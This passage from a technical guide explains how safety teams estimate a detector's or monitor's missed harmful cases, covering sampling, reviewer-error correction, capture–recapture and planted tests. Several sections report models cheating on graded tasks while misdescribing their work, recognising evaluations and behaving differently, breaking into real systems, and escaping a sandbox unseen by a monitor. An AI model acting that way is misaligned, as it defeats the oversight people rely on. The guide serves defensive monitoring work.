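Selection distorts other measures too, and can raise or lower them. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier whose AUROC on random data was 0.830. Testing it only on its highest-scoring half of the cases reduced the figure to 0.719. Testing it on cases selected by a second classifier, accurate but uncorrelated with the first, raised the figure to 0.936. Cook's correction recovers the right value in the first situation, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, including those of the untested cases.

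### Reviews that find nothing

The simplest remedy is a uniform sample, in which every unflagged exchange has the same chance of review. Let p be the share of unflagged exchanges that are misses. A sample of n exchanges contains no miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n reviews without a miss, the team can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

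If the team reviews 3,000 exchanges and finds no misses, p could still be 0.1%. That would mean about 1,000 misses a day and a recall of 60/1,060, or 6%.

The table shows the likely results of 3,000 reviews when the true number of misses is 40. The last column uses the highest number of misses compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Misses found | Chance | Estimated misses per day | Estimated recall | Recall could be as low as |
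|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| 1 | 11% | 333 | 15% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 666 | 8% | 3% |

The estimate is right on average, but no single sample gives a result close to 40. Repeating the sample every day for 100 days would find about 12 misses. If the traffic and the detector stayed the same, that would put the daily number of misses between roughly 21 and 70, and recall between 46% and 74%. Estimating the number to within 20% would require finding about 96 misses, which would take about 2.4 million reviews.

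Uniform samples work much better when harm is more common. In *NaijaHate*, nearly 50 of the 30,000 random tweets (about 0.16%) were hateful. That was enough to show that detectors that scored 83% to 90% in average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) on curated test sets scored only 34% on representative data. A sample of the same size from the running example's unflagged traffic would contain about one miss.

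### The discarded-document test

Lawyers use a similar test, called elusion testing. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search its files for relevant documents, and keyword searches or trained classifiers discard most of the files. Reviewers then read a random sample of the discarded documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as FN/(FN + TN), the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In the running example, it is 40/999,500, or 0.004%. The test is common for trained classifiers, but e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a case where the court required it for a keyword search.

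In a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, a court-appointed special master oversaw the test. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, he defined the discarded set to include both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. The decision on FindLaw reports that this set held 590,706 documents and that a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones. Scaling up gives about 490 relevant documents in the whole set, with a 95% range from about 60 to 1,800. Calculating recall also requires the number of relevant documents that the search found.

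The sample size is a convention in the profession. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation" on the number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for presenting such margins as if they applied to recall. In the running example, two percentage points of the unflagged traffic is about 20,000 exchanges. With 60 harmful exchanges caught and up to 20,000 missed, recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

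Some teams stop only when a sample contains no relevant document, and otherwise retrain and sample again. Lewis and colleagues warn that this biases the result, because the process is most likely to stop on a lucky sample. A detector that misses 1,000 exchanges a day has a 5% chance of passing this test with a sample of 3,000. If retraining changes nothing and the team tries up to ten times, that chance grows to 40%.

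Choosing a threshold on a small sample introduces a milder form of the same bias. Suppose a team has ten randomly chosen harmful exchanges and lowers the threshold until the detector catches eight. By the formula in Lewis and colleagues' analysis, true recall will average 8/11, or 73%, instead of 80%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to lower the threshold until the detector caught all of 14 such exchanges, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. At a prevalence of 0.01%, finding 30 harmful exchanges takes about 300,000 random reviews.

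The flagged cases need checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant or irrelevant. If ten of the team's 60 confirmed alarms were really harmless, recall would be 50/90, or 56%, instead of 60%.

### Sampling high scores more heavily

To draw a stratified sample, the team divides the unflagged exchanges into groups, usually by score, and samples randomly from each. It multiplies the share of misses in each sample by the size of the group it came from, and adds up the results to estimate the total number of misses. Begg and Greenes's correction does the same with two groups of patients. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people label every sampled case.

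Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are in the top 1% of unflagged scores, and the team does 2,000 of its 3,000 reviews there.

| | Top 1% | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 9,995 | 989,505 |
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| Reviews | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses found, on average | 6 | 0.01 |
| Misses that each find represents | 5 | 990 |

Reviewers will find about six misses in the top group, each representing five, which gives the correct figure of 30 for that group. They will find no misses in the rest 99% of the time. When that happens, the team would estimate 30 misses in total and a recall of 67%, not far from the true 60%.

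But the result would probably look the same if the detector were much worse. If the lower group contained 1,000 misses instead of ten, 1,000 reviews would still have a 36% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of that size is consistent with nearly 3,000 misses in the lower group, so recall could be as low as 2%. The uniform sample sets a tighter upper limit on the number of misses, even though it usually finds none. High scores help a team find borderline misses, but the team has to review low-scoring exchanges to put an upper limit on the number of confident misses.

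The best division of reviews therefore depends on what the team wants. The most precise estimate comes from dividing the reviews in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of that group that are misses. In this example, only about 450 of the 3,000 reviews would go to the top group. The standard error would be about 67 misses, compared with 100 for the division in the table and 115 for a uniform sample. But reviewers would find only one or two misses instead of six, which gives the developers fewer examples for retraining.

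Nobody knows p for each group beforehand, so Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group so that a group with no positives in the pilot still receives reviews. Their best designs needed as few as half the labels that uniform sampling did. In that test, 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, about a thousand times the share of misses in the running example. When they made toxic comments rarer, dividing the comments into more groups stopped helping.

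### Pinterest's daily estimates

A team can give each case its own selection probability instead of forming groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled this way daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The system estimates the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and a language model labels the sampled items according to the written policy.

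Item j receives the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν · (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where Cⱼ is its number of views that day and sⱼ its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The probability of selecting item j on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, pⱼ = wⱼ/Σwₖ.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator then corrects for the uneven selection. With Y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views is

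θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ),

where both sums run over the sampled items. As with the importance weights for adversarial searches, dividing by the selection probability cancels out the preference for high scores on average.

Using scores to choose the sample works only if the scores never serve as labels. If a team skipped low-scoring items and recorded them as harmless, its estimate would leave out every harmful item that scored low. When Pinterest replaces the model that provides the scores, it calculates the estimate with both the old and the new scores, and the two results should agree within their margins of error.

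The constant ε is a small positive floor that gives even items that score zero some chance of selection. Items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. The size of the floor strongly affects how often confident misses are selected. Suppose the unflagged exchanges in the running example have an average score of 0.01, each counts as one view, and the team makes 3,000 draws a day.

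| Sampling rule | Daily chance of drawing a miss that scores 0.3 | Daily chance of drawing a miss that scores 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Score plus a floor of 0.000001 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Score plus a floor of 0.01 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 660 |
| Uniform | 1 in 333 | 1 in 333 |

Each find also represents that many misses. With the smallest floor, the confident miss would turn up about once in 90 years and would then add 33,000 to that day's estimate. A floor equal to the average score has the same effect as choosing half the sample by score and half at random. The confident miss is then half as likely to appear as in a uniform sample, and the borderline miss is 15 times as likely.

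Very uneven weights also make an estimate imprecise. Pinterest's dashboards track this with the effective sample size, (Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ², where aᵢ = Cᵢ/pᵢ. If 99 reviews have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, that one review carries about half the total weight, and the effective sample size of the 100 reviews is 199²/10,099, or about 4.

Dobi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated collection of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy, with 10,000 labels per trial. Using the scores (γ = 1) made the 95% interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. A sample with more violations can give a worse estimate of how common they are. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

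Another trial used less accurate scores. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63% because the sample contained fewer violations. The effective sample size barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations found in the sample.

The simulation provides little evidence about confident misses because it contained almost none. The researchers drew the scores of violating items from a distribution that would put only about three in a million below 0.1. Even with the least accurate scores, the figure would be about 1.5%. On the real platform, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, using scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, and a higher share of violations doesn't show how many low-scoring violations the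 sample missed.

### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

So far the reviewer has always been right. Let θ be the true share of misses among unflagged exchanges, r the reviewer's recall and f the reviewer's false-positive rate. In a uniform sample, the reviewer will call a share m of exchanges harmful, where

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The first term counts real misses that the reviewer recognises, and the second counts harmless exchanges that the reviewer gets wrong. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

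θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for cases where a language model is the reviewer, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it instead of reporting the raw share.

When a harm is rare, a reviewer's false positives distort the prevalence estimate much more than the reviewer's misses do. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%, nearly double the true value. Without false positives, the reviewer's misses would lower the measured prevalence only to 0.09%.

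The error is far larger in the running example because only 0.004% of unflagged exchanges are misses. The same reviewer would label 0.1036% of them harmful, giving an estimate of about 1,035 misses a day instead of 40, and a recall of 5% instead of 60%.

The correction gives 40 again if the team knows r and f exactly. But if the team believes f is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it will calculate 151 misses, and if it believes f is 0.11%, it will calculate −71. Estimating f to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 exchanges verified as harmless.

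This problem arises in practice even in less extreme settings. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to the rate at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the reviewer's false-positive rate from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction can greatly amplify bias when r − f is small. Because the correction divides by r − f, an error in m becomes five times larger when r − f is 0.2 but hardly changes when it is 0.9.

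Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and considers correcting it once f exceeds about a tenth of that figure. In the running example f is about 97% of the measured figure, so neither the corrected nor the uncorrected figure is usable. The second opinions recommended earlier would reduce f. If two reviewers each wrongly judge one harmless exchange in 1,000 to be harmful, and their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge the same exchange once in a million. Across all traffic, that would be about one false miss a day instead of 1,000. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because Dobi and colleagues found that false positives were mostly borderline material, on which two reviewers are likely to make the same mistake.

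### Reviewers with the detector's blind spots

The correction also assumes that the reviewer's recall, r, is the same for the detector's misses as for the cases used to measure it. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random subsample of the sample, which is the right way to estimate r. In the running example, though, such a subsample would hardly ever contain a miss. A team would be tempted to measure r on its confirmed alarms instead, which are the harmful exchanges that were easy for the detector to catch.

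Suppose a reviewer model recognises 90% of the harmful exchanges among the alarms but only 20% of the misses. Even if the team could review all unflagged traffic with no false positives, it would find eight of the 40 misses. Dividing eight by 0.9 to correct for the reviewer's errors gives an estimate of about nine misses and an apparent recall of 87%. If the reviewer recognised none of the misses, the team would calculate a recall of 100%. A larger sample would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

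*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that an automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in those conversations. Because m is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less whatever the values of r and f, so no correction can recover the missing defects.

The model that judged a set of 220 conversations wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the check passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The misses were therefore not simply bugs that the model overlooked. A team whose reviewer reports no misses should read what the reviewer wrote before blaming the reviewer's judgement.

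Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight conversations were flagged by both. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. The overlap gives some indication of how many defects both missed, but only to the extent that the annotators miss different ones.

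## Checking a detector against independent evidence

A team can guard against blind spots that the detector and the reviewer share by collecting harmful cases found in other ways, such as through user complaints, employee reports or patterns across many accounts. This can also yield harmful cases much faster than random sampling.

### What independence requires

A source of evidence can reveal a detector's false negatives if the detector's score doesn't determine which cases the source covers and its verdict doesn't determine how people label them. User complaints meet both conditions if someone reads each one and judges the exchange it is about. They fail the first condition if the team sorts them by detector score and reads only the top of the list.

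Estimating recall also requires that the harmful cases an independent source finds be, on average, as easy for the detector to catch as the harmful cases the source misses. Few sources meet that condition. A second detector is a particularly doubtful choice, since the detectors Karne tested tended to miss the same requests.

An agent's description of its own work is not independent evidence either. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. Peralice at first suspected false positives because the model's explanations looked honest, but the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described.

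Independent evidence sometimes turns up by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models access to the open internet and they broke into real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Weeks later, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found a set with internet access that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, seven months old. The search had never covered that transcript, so no detector had misjudged it, and a larger sample from the original 141,000 would not have revealed it.

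### Comparing clusters of conversations

Anthropic made an early large comparison of this kind using Clio, a system that groups chatbot conversations by subject and gives each group a title and summary, so that analysts can study how people use a model without reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). To check the company's safety classifiers, the researchers took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

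The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were more useful. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy prohibited. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, so the remaining 40% and 69% are not miss rates. The comparison also revealed false alarms about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

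Grouping helps because a single disagreement could be either model's mistake. If the classifiers pass a hundred translations that the other model flags as concerning, there is probably a systematic gap, and the cluster's title describes it in terms a developer can act on. Clusters can also reveal harm that no single conversation contains. For example, one group of accounts was generating keywords for search-engine spam, but none of their individual conversations broke the rules. A detector that scores conversations one at a time would miss this at any reasonable threshold.

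However, the correlation does not measure recall. If a classifier flagged exactly half of the harmful conversations in every cluster, and nothing else, its flag rate would correlate perfectly with the share of harmful conversations, but its recall would be 50%. Averages also hide rare misses. Suppose harmless conversations score 1 and harmful ones score 5. Twenty harmful conversations in a cluster of 10,000 would raise its average by only 0.008. The paper's comparison chart omits clusters that average below 1.75, so with these scores, almost 19% of a cluster's conversations would have to be harmful for it to appear there.

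Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also treated the concern score as the truth for this comparison, so any harm that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to recognise would have looked like agreement. The method is cheap, though. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the million exchanges in the running example would cost about $490 a day.

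### Following users' reactions

A user's reaction can reveal a fault that can't be seen in the answer alone. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then judge whether something the chatbot did might have caused the change. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

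In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The answer could have passed as a reasonable reading of the request until the user reported that all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user grew frustrated after waiting for hours. To check a detector against such cases, a team would look up the detector's score for each confirmed violation.

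Searching only the conversations where moods worsen would still miss most violations, even if violations are twice as common there. Suppose moods worsen in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would cover 20 violations and miss 90. By comparison, using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. But searching by mood can find violations with low risk scores.

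The method is suited to finding faults that users dislike, but not harmful help that they wanted. OpenAI still found one probable scam this way, a request to polish a message asking someone for a gift card. The judge noticed it because the message itself expressed distress, and Sheahan calls the find fortunate.

An angry user may also influence the judge. A team could remove the user's later messages before asking whether the answer was at fault, but the judge would then have missed the problem with the macro. It may be best to collect verdicts with and without those messages and have a person review the cases where they differ. Sheahan tested judges against labels from human experts and found that newer models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. That test had a higher proportion of violations than ordinary traffic, so the judges' alarms would be correct less often in live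 use.

### Estimating the total from two sources

A safety team can estimate how many cases a detector misses by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a quarter of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The safety team treats the detector's confirmed finds as the marked fish.

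Let N be the number of harmful cases, n₁ the number that the detector finds, n₂ the number that a second source finds, and m the number that both find. If the detector does as well on the second source's cases as on harmful cases in general, then

m/n₂ = n₁/N, and therefore N = n₁n₂/m.

In the running example, the detector finds 60 harmful exchanges a day. Suppose user reports lead to 20, 15 of which the detector also found. The estimated total is then 60 × 20/15 = 80 harmful exchanges, which would put recall at 60/80, or 75%. Recall can also be estimated from the reported exchanges alone, since the detector found 15 of those 20, which is also 75%.

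But there are really 100 harmful exchanges, and recall is 60%. The estimate is wrong if both sources find easy cases more often than hard ones, as in this breakdown.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Detector finds | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Second source finds | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Both find | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Estimate, n₁n₂/m | 56 | 44 | 80 |

The detector catches 87.5% of the easy exchanges and 25% of the hard ones, whether or not a user reports them. But 16 of the 20 reports (80%) concern easy exchanges, which make up only 56% of the total, so testing the detector on reported exchanges overstates how much it catches in live traffic.

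The size of the error follows from a covariance. Let aᵢ be the chance that the detector finds exchange i and bᵢ the chance that the second source does. If the two are unrelated for any given exchange, the expected overlap is

Σaᵢbᵢ = N(āb̄ + cov(a, b)),

where ā and b̄ are averages over all harmful exchanges. The estimated total is then about N·āb̄/(āb̄ + cov(a, b)). Here āb̄ is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the covariance is 0.03, so the estimate is 0.12/0.15 of the true total, or 80.

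The covariance can also be negative. If the detector blocks the exchanges it flags, users have less reason to report them, so the overlap shrinks. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the overlap when the detector finds 60 exchanges and the second source finds 20.

| Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated recall | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 100% | Users report only what the detector also catches |
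| 15 | 80 | 75% | Both sources favour easy cases |
| 12 | 100 | 60% | The sources are unrelated |
| 6 | 200 | 30% | Users mostly report what the detector let through |

Estimating easy and hard cases separately and adding the results gives the correct 100, so it makes sense to split the data by anything that might affect both sources, such as language or subject. However, the estimate of 44 for the hard cases depends on a single shared exchange. With two shared exchanges it would have been 22, and with none the formula would divide by zero. A common variant, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids the division by zero and gives 79 for the whole example.

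No split helps with harm that neither source can find. If the traffic contained another 100 exchanges with such harm, true recall would be 30%, but the counts would stay the same and the team would still calculate 75%. A third source can help the team model which pairs tend to find the same cases, but not detect a weakness common to all three.

With so few reports, the error is hard to notice. Catching 15 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 51% to 91%, which includes the true 60%. After 100 similar days, the interval would narrow to 73% to 77% and exclude 60%.

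Two annotators read 80 conversations with the coffee brand's ordering agent and together flagged 16 for defects. The formula gives an estimate of 15 × 9/8, or about 17 conversations with defects. This result is reassuring only about defects that a careful reader can see, because both annotators worked from the same text.

### Employee reports and known incidents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported.

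Capture–recapture would estimate recall at 100% from this complete overlap. But employees mostly notice misconduct that interferes with their work or stands out in what they read, and a monitor with access to the agent's full reasoning and actions should catch such cases easily. Even for these cases, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If the monitor missed none of 30 reported cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

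According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests and red-teaming. In five months the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and no real session triggered the highest level. OpenAI would see no severe alerts from real sessions if no agent had schemed against it, but also if one had and the monitor had missed it. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from unusual or local set-ups, was outside the monitor's coverage. If the share was anywhere near 0.1%, that is still at least several thousand sessions, and they are not a random sample.

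By October 2026 OpenAI had several sources of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding to the results. The company evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers attack the monitors.

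Known incidents can also serve as a second source. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Even if the four were a fair sample, a search with 47% recall would find all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the wider search, so it was likely to look for the right signs. The much wider coverage is stronger evidence than finding the four again, because incomplete coverage had caused the earlier miss.

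### Planting cases in live traffic

If a team can't find enough real misses, it can plant harmful cases and count how many the detector catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades, using a practice called threat image projection. During ordinary work, software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to respond as usual and learns immediately afterwards that the threat was fictional. Supervisors can then calculate each screener's detection rate, which they couldn't do with real bombs because those are far too rare. Screeners also find out about every planted threat they miss.

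A safety team can plant harmful exchanges as described in the first section, but the detector had already scored those cases low. To estimate recall, the team has to choose cases without looking at their scores and exclude the planted cases from its traffic statistics.

If the detector catches 190 of 200 planted cases, its recall on cases like these is 95%, with a range from 91% to 98%. Uniform sampling would need millions of reviews to reach that precision. But this recall covers only the first stage. If a later filter passes on 80% of the alarms and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful cases they read, people will identify only 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 68%, of the planted cases. The team should therefore count how many planted cases reviewers recognised as harmful and measure how long that took.

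The planted cases can also change how people work. People tend to overlook more of what they are looking for when it is very rare, so reviewers who see several planted cases a day may stay more alert. That would be good for safety, but the measured rate would no longer describe a team without planted cases.

### When planted cases differ from live ones

Recall on planted cases applies to live traffic only if the planted cases and live traffic contain a similar mix of harm. The detector in the capture–recapture example would have a recall of 81% on a planted set in which nine out of ten cases are easy, compared with 60% on live traffic. The team could correct for this if it knew the share of hard cases in live traffic, but it usually doesn't.

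Planted cases may also have a recognisable style, especially if one language model wrote them all. A detector that has trained on earlier planted cases can use that style as a shortcut, as Karne's classifier did with indirect wording. The team can check for this by planting harmless cases in the same style. If the detector flags these much more often than ordinary harmless traffic, its recall on the planted harmful cases probably overstates its recall on real ones.

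The effort put into preparing planted cases can greatly affect a monitor's measured miss rate. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of planted harmful actions, depending on how the researchers had prepared them.

The team can also plant a situation instead of a finished transcript, giving an agent an opportunity to misbehave and checking whether the monitor notices. This adds a difficulty, because the result depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the monitor's performance. An agent that recognises the test may act differently than it would in live use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked this and related properties in AISI's tests of new models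 before release. They concluded that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A team that kept only the runs in which Claude did not raise the question would keep 40 of every 1,000. Even those would be doubtful, because a model can recognize that it is in a test without writing that down.

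A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. For a forum post, peralice added a line to one cheating test saying that the test belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls the results very tentative, and peralice had picked this line because it seemed the most revealing. If the effect is real, a team that relied on tests Fable 5.2 recognised as such would underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of almost five.

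Anthropic looks for such effects inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

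A monitor's measured recall also depends on which harmful acts the agent avoids when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent's harmful acts in live use divide into the same 56 easy and 44 hard cases as before. Measured recall will be 70% instead of 60% if the agent avoids half of the hard cases during testing, and 49% if it avoids half of the easy ones. A fall in the total number of harmful acts doesn't show which kind the agent avoided.

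Results from one model may not apply to the next. In another AISI experiment, which 凤凰网科技 also describes, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can access, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, a team that had tested such a monitor only on older models' attempts would have expected far fewer undetected escapes.

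A team can test a monitor on recorded incidents without the agent recognising the test, because the agent has already acted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that monitors typically review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and a stored transcript contains both. But a team can only replay incidents that somebody noticed, and these are likely to include too many easy cases.

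## Testing whether a remedy worked

A retrained detector may catch more harmful cases in a test without being better at telling them from harmless ones. Its threshold may have moved, its new training data may resemble the test cases, or retraining on almost any new data might have had the same effect. A before-and-after test can rule out these explanations in five steps.

1. Set both versions to the same false-positive rate on recent harmless traffic.
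2. Run both with the hard rule that the team will deploy.
3. Measure recall on misses from sources and search methods that played no part in the repair.
4. Compare the result with a control version, retrained after the same number of reviews of randomly chosen cases.
5. Check that recall on other kinds of harm has not fallen.

The team should settle its thresholds and test cases before it sees results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a procedure that freezes the probe, then the threshold, and uses the test data only once. Test data can easily influence the design. For example, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that worked best on the same red-team exchanges they used to report the results. Equal weights did nearly as well for their best pair, so the bias there is probably small.

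### Matching the false-positive rate

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set detectors to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was protecting. With Llama-2, moving MTK's threshold so that its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% increased its recall on one family of attacks from 11% to 100%. A repair that only moved the threshold by that amount would have appeared to fix all of the detector's misses on that family.

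Setting a low false-alarm rate reliably takes many harmless cases. By Gao's formula, a team that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below α needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A team with only the minimum number has to set the threshold at the highest score among them. The team also has to decide what counts as one case. If an agent's task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, a rate of 5% per chance becomes 40% per task.

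An overall false-positive rate can hide a rise in false alarms in one kind of traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts and flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. A probe that instead took the highest value of a running average missed 1.7% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of the ordinary long prompts. The team should match the false-positive rates within each main kind of traffic.

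Some detectors cannot be set to an exact false-positive rate because their scores take only a few values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing and got only 11 different values. One threshold gave a false-positive rate of 4.0% and a recall of 93.8%, and a stricter one gave 0.8% and 87.5%. For such detectors, a team should compare performance before and after the remedy at several thresholds.

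### Testing the system that will run

Using the hard rule avoids the gap between soft and hard gates described earlier, but the software around the detector can also fail. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through however good the classifiers were, so test cases should pass through the whole system.

An agent monitor also needs to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count an alarm as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it carries out the attacker's goal. They tested 17 monitor configurations on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Some configurations ranked harmful and harmless runs well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but all were poor at raising timely alarms. A retrained monitor has not improved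 much if it catches more of these attacks only after the data has been stolen.

### Comparing the repair with a control

An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows why a control is useful. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with examples of one attack family. In the control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Both times, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives recall on the targeted family and average recall on eleven others.

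| Protected model | Targeted: before | Targeted: control | Targeted: repair | Others: before | Others: control | Others: repair |
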